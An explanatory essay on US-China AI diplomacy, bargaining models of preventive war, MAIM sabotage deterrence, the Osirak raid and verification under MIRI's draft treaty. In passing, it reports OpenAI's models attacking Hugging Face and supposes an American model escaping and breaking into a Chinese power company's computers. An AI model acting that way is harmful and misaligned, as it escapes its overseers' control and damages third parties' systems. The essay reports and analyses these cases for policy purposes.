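Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though ABC News' *China and the US agree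 to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement on the summit gave few details.

Two days after the meeting, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to what he considers hoaxes, such as climate change. He also didn't want to work with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports these remarks. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that on 29 September, the day he signed the White House Accord with the AI companies, he said governing AI together with Xi would hurt American firms.

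China's ambassador, Xie Feng, was much keener, telling Newsweek that the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race". He also pointed out that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used an open Chinese model to help stop them, as the Washington Examiner's *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports. China leads in open models, so Xie was also promoting Chinese technology, but a country that wants others to adopt its models does have a stake in their safety.

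The next talks came in November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen, and Bessent afterwards stressed their agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He thought this could hold however hard the countries competed, AsiaOne reports. On the same day, Trump promised Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026).

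The military agreement extends one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is sensible, but neither side can check whether the other keeps it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation still counts as "involved", and nobody outside the command post can tell whether he thought about it.

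The incident channel may prove more useful. If an American model escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken about 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. But a channel helps only if both sides use it. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

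Neither promise limits how capable AI may become. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027.

### Why states fight wars that both sides lose by

To judge how a dispute over technology might escalate to war, it helps to know why wars happen at all, given that they destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over. The political scientist James Fearon asked this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

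Suppose two states want control of a shipping lane that is worth 1 a year to either of them. Each cares 90% as much about next year as about this year, so owning the lane forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A war would permanently decide who owns the lane and would cost each side 1. If one state has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to its rival. Without fighting, they could divide the full 10, and any division that gives the first state more than 5 and its rival more than 3 leaves both better off than war would. Fearon gave three reasons why they might still fail to agree on one.

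One is *private information*. If each state privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 6 from a war, and no division of 10 can give them both that much. They can't settle the disagreement by telling each other how strong they are, because each has a reason to exaggerate. Some kinds of strength also disappear when a state reveals them. A hole in the rival's computer security is useful only until the rival learns of it and fixes it. AI is likely to make this problem worse, because companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders have seen them.

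Another possible reason for war is that the stake is *indivisible*, like a throne. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because the side that gives way can usually take something else in return. The profits and cures from a superintelligence would be easy to share. Control of the machine might be hard to share. Two states could still agree to use it jointly, but whoever physically held it could break the agreement. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell argued that the problem in disputes over indivisible things is generally that one side can't be trusted to keep a promise.

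Fearon called that a *commitment problem*, and it is the most worrying of his explanations for AI.

### How much of a shift would start a war

Suppose the rival is a year away from a breakthrough, perhaps a superintelligence it can control, and that this will cut the state's chance of winning a war from 60% to 20%. A war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the state. Assume that the rival, once stronger, will concede only as much as the state could get by fighting. Today the rival can offer at most the lane for this year, which is worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the state, while war now is worth 5.

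So the state attacks. The rival would rather promise the state 6 than fight, since war will leave the rival with only 3. But the rival would have to hand over most of the 6 after the breakthrough, when nothing would make it keep its promise.

If the breakthrough cuts the state's chance only to 55%, a war next year is worth 4.5 and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so the state slightly prefers peace. The largest sudden fall it will tolerate is about five and a half percentage points.

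Limiting the size of each shift can therefore prevent war, even if the shifts add up. If the state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 20% over eight years, by five points a year, it never has a reason to attack under the same assumptions, though the rival ends up just as strong as if the shift had happened all at once. This is a reason for pacing AI development that is separate from controlling AI, since a leading country that advances gradually gives others less reason to stop it by force.

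Even if the breakthrough is uncertain, the state does better by attacking when it sees more than about a 14% chance that its odds will fall to 20%. This assumes that the odds would otherwise stay where they are.

These results depend on war doing little damage. If the damage to each side were 6 rather than 1, the state would gain nothing by attacking and would take its year of peace. A war between nuclear powers could do more damage than everything they were fighting over is worth, which is the best reason to think that the United States and China won't start one over AI. The assumption about concessions is also harsh. Germany could defeat Luxembourg in a day but doesn't demand tribute, because strong countries often gain more by trading with weak ones than by forcing concessions from them. However, the weaker country's choice before a breakthrough depends on whether it expects to be treated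 like Luxembourg.

Trump refused joint work with China on the grounds that the United States is far ahead. Export controls are meant to widen that lead, but in this model, a lead that keeps growing gives the other side a motive to attack.

An embargo has helped start a war before. In the summer of 1941, the United States responded to Japan's conquests in Asia by cutting off oil exports to Japan, which had been getting roughly 80% of its oil from the United States. Japanese planners had already considered war. They could calculate how long their reserves would last, and they concluded after the embargo that if they were going to fight, they had to do it while the navy still had fuel. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

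Chip controls put much less pressure on China than the oil embargo put on Japan. Without oil, Japan's existing ships would have stopped, but a Chinese army without the newest chips can still do everything it did last year. China also has its own chips and smuggled ones. The two cases would be more alike if the controls worked perfectly and Chinese leaders came to believe that the country that wins the AI race will dominate the others. The controls may also affect the risk of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China can't buy those chips, it has less to lose from a war that stops the factories.

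### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

All-out war is not the only thing a state can do about a rival's breakthrough. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states could sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that the threat of this could deter anyone from starting one. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the *mutual assured destruction* (MAD) that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. Their argument has roughly five premises:

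1. The first state to build superintelligence would either dominate the others or lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten their survival.
2. Rivals would rather sabotage the project than let this happen.
3. They would learn about it in time.
4. They could disable it, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, without paying too high a price.
5. A state that expects all this will not try to dominate the world through AI.

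Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". They want governments to make it more stable by stating what they would attack and how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities.

The argument depends on rival leaders believing the first premise, whether or not it is true. It isn't obvious that they do. Trump thinks the danger is a hoax. Xie said that relations between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", which is not how people usually describe a threat to survival. If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as a valuable industry, they have no reason to risk a war over it. But they could change their minds quickly, and a frightening demonstration by an American laboratory would probably be enough.

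Events in 2026 offer a partial test. Hendrycks and his coauthors worry most about an intelligence recursion, their term for very fast recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Amodei says the early stages have begun, and China's known responses have been to complain about export controls, learn what it can from American models and ask for talks. Beijing may think the dangerous stage is still some way off. Or copying a rival's work may simply be easier than destroying it, and keep the gap tolerably small. If so, American efforts to stop the copying would leave China with fewer alternatives to sabotage.

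In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold challenged the third premise. Spies can count data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more than another data centre and can appear suddenly, as DeepSeek's cheap model did. Spying hard enough to be sure of a rival's progress could itself provoke a crisis.

False alarms are as dangerous as missed projects. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a forbidden project in any given year. A spy agency detects 95% of real projects and raises a false alarm in 2% of years without one. Even for an agency this good, about half of all alarms would be false, because real projects are so rare. If a government bombed a data centre after every alarm, about half of its strikes would hit data centres with no forbidden project.

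Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious attempt at superintelligence would be hard to hide, since it would involve enormous facilities and many people at companies with poor security. They add that deterrence doesn't require certain detection, because a state may hold back if it thinks its rivals are likely to find out. That seems right about deterrence, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to act on a doubtful report.

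States would also have to decide exactly what to forbid. AI improves a little every month, so a state could always go slightly further without crossing an obvious line, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line has to be clear, and early enough to leave time for a response. The defenders of MAIM suggest drawing it at intelligence recursion, and point out that nuclear powers have lived with vague red lines for decades. But recursion also comes in degrees. In the essay that Lifland discusses, Amodei calls it "a broad spectrum of activities", from AI that helps to filter training data to AI that builds its successor unaided.

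In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that threats of this kind would be stabilising. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on American soil, and the president would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether more strikes were coming. Hendrycks and his coauthors answer that a state could begin with covert measures and escalate only if those failed, and that rivals will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it.

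Covert measures carry less risk of war, but they are a poor deterrent. Sabotage can deter a government only if the government knows that it happened and why, which means the sabotage is no longer covert. If a training run keeps failing, for example, an engineer may blame the software.

### Nuclear deterrence and the raid on Osirak

Despite its name, MAIM is very different from nuclear deterrence because it is a threat of preventive attack. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can retaliate even after the other has struck first, so neither gains by striking and both can wait for years without acting. MAIM requires a state to carry out sabotage before it suffers any harm, against something that might turn out to be harmless, and the state gains if the sabotage succeeds.

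Governments have often considered such attacks and decided against them. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied how to stop China from getting the bomb and asked whether the Soviet Union would help. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China was poor and had few ways to strike the United States, so the shift in power was tolerable.

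Israel made the opposite choice about Iraq. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Supporters have long called the raid a success, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

Historians are less sure. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was badly suited to making material for a bomb, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Using Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a weapon, without a firm decision or a proper programme. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed far more people and money to a secret programme that enriched uranium instead. Iraq had made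 alarming progress by 1991, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

The Israeli raid on Iraq's reactor seems to have blocked one route to a bomb, but also to have made Iraq more determined to build one and harder to monitor. Nobody knows what Iraq would have done had the reactor survived. Such strikes don't always backfire, since Syria apparently never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

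An attack on an AI project would probably achieve less than either raid. It would destroy chips, which a rich country can replace, but the researchers would still know their methods and would surely have copies of the model elsewhere. The attacked country would also have good reason to hide its next project, although a large data centre is hard to hide. Israel also chose weak targets. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate, while China and the United States could devastate each other.

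### What a treaty would count

States that can't trust each other's promises may still keep an agreement if each can see that the other is keeping it. MIRI's researchers wrote a full draft of such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids its members to train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervises training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

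These limits are very strict. Training GPT-4 in 2022 probably took OpenAI around 20 times as many operations as the draft allows. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach the limit in seven hours. A cluster of 16 would need about five years, which is why the draft can leave such small clusters alone. But each operation achieves more as algorithms improve, so the coalition would have to keep lowering the limits.

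The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance with the agreement harder to check. The coalition would set up a technical body to carry out inspections, with help from national spy agencies and whistleblowers.

Inspectors could start by counting chips as they leave the few factories that make them, but they would also need to know what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips record a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights from time to time. The developer would keep a log of the training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they led from one fingerprint to the next. These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, but inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden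 run, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project hope for a deal with China. It could follow MIRI's draft, which they call Plan S, or their own Plan A. Either would serve their aim of preventing AI that could threaten human survival until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Under their Plan B, the United States would try to slow China down if the talks failed.

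Most governments would find a deal that allowed some progress more attractive than a ban, but it would be harder to verify. To enforce a ban on large training runs, inspectors would only need to detect that a run was happening. To enforce an international version of the research caps that Lifland favours for American companies, they would have to distinguish research from everything else a company uses its chips for. An American auditor could do this by reading OpenAI's records, but a Chinese inspector who read them would learn what OpenAI was working on, and OpenAI would suspect him of having come to spy. Shavit's fingerprints are one attempt to let inspectors check a claim about a model without seeing the model.

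CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. The superpowers could count each other's missile silos from space, and a missile has only one use.

### Punishing a country that cheats

Under MIRI's draft, the coalition would respond to a breach with trade restrictions and sanctions, and could escalate to sabotage or, as a last resort, armed force. It could do the same to countries that had never joined, because a single country outside the agreement could otherwise build superintelligence, which would affect everyone. But a country that never signed would have broken no promise, and international law does not allow others to attack it for building a computer unless the Security Council agrees.

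The threat might work against small countries. The United States and China together could cut almost anyone off from advanced chips, and would rarely need to go further. But if one of the two cheated, the other would face the same choice as a state in Fearon's model. Sanctions take years to have much effect, and a country on the verge of superintelligence might not care about them. An attack could lead to nuclear war. The country that cheated would know this too, and once inspectors had caught it, it might decide it was safest to finish building superintelligence as fast as possible, or to strike first.

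The most believable punishment for breaking an agreement is that the other country stops complying as well. This deters cheating only if the other country could catch up before the cheater gained much from its head start. An agreement would therefore be safer if both countries stayed at about the same level and kept researchers and chips ready to resume. Inspectors would have to accept this readiness, even though it looks a lot like preparing to cheat.

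Low limits also help because a country that stopped far short of superintelligence would need a long time to reach it in secret. Inspectors would have longer to notice, and each month of cheating would shift the balance of power only slightly. If both countries were allowed to stop just short of superintelligence, one of them could reach it in weeks. The strict limits in MIRI's draft make it hard for governments to accept, but they would also make it easier to respond to cheating without going to war.

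A treaty would also give governments a way to investigate a doubtful report. A state that suspects its rival could demand an inspection instead of having to choose between ignoring the evidence and acting on it, and an innocent rival would have a good reason to agree. If the rival refused, suspicion would grow, and so would the pressure to act. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors for years after 1991, although he had by then given up his nuclear programme, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons it no longer had.
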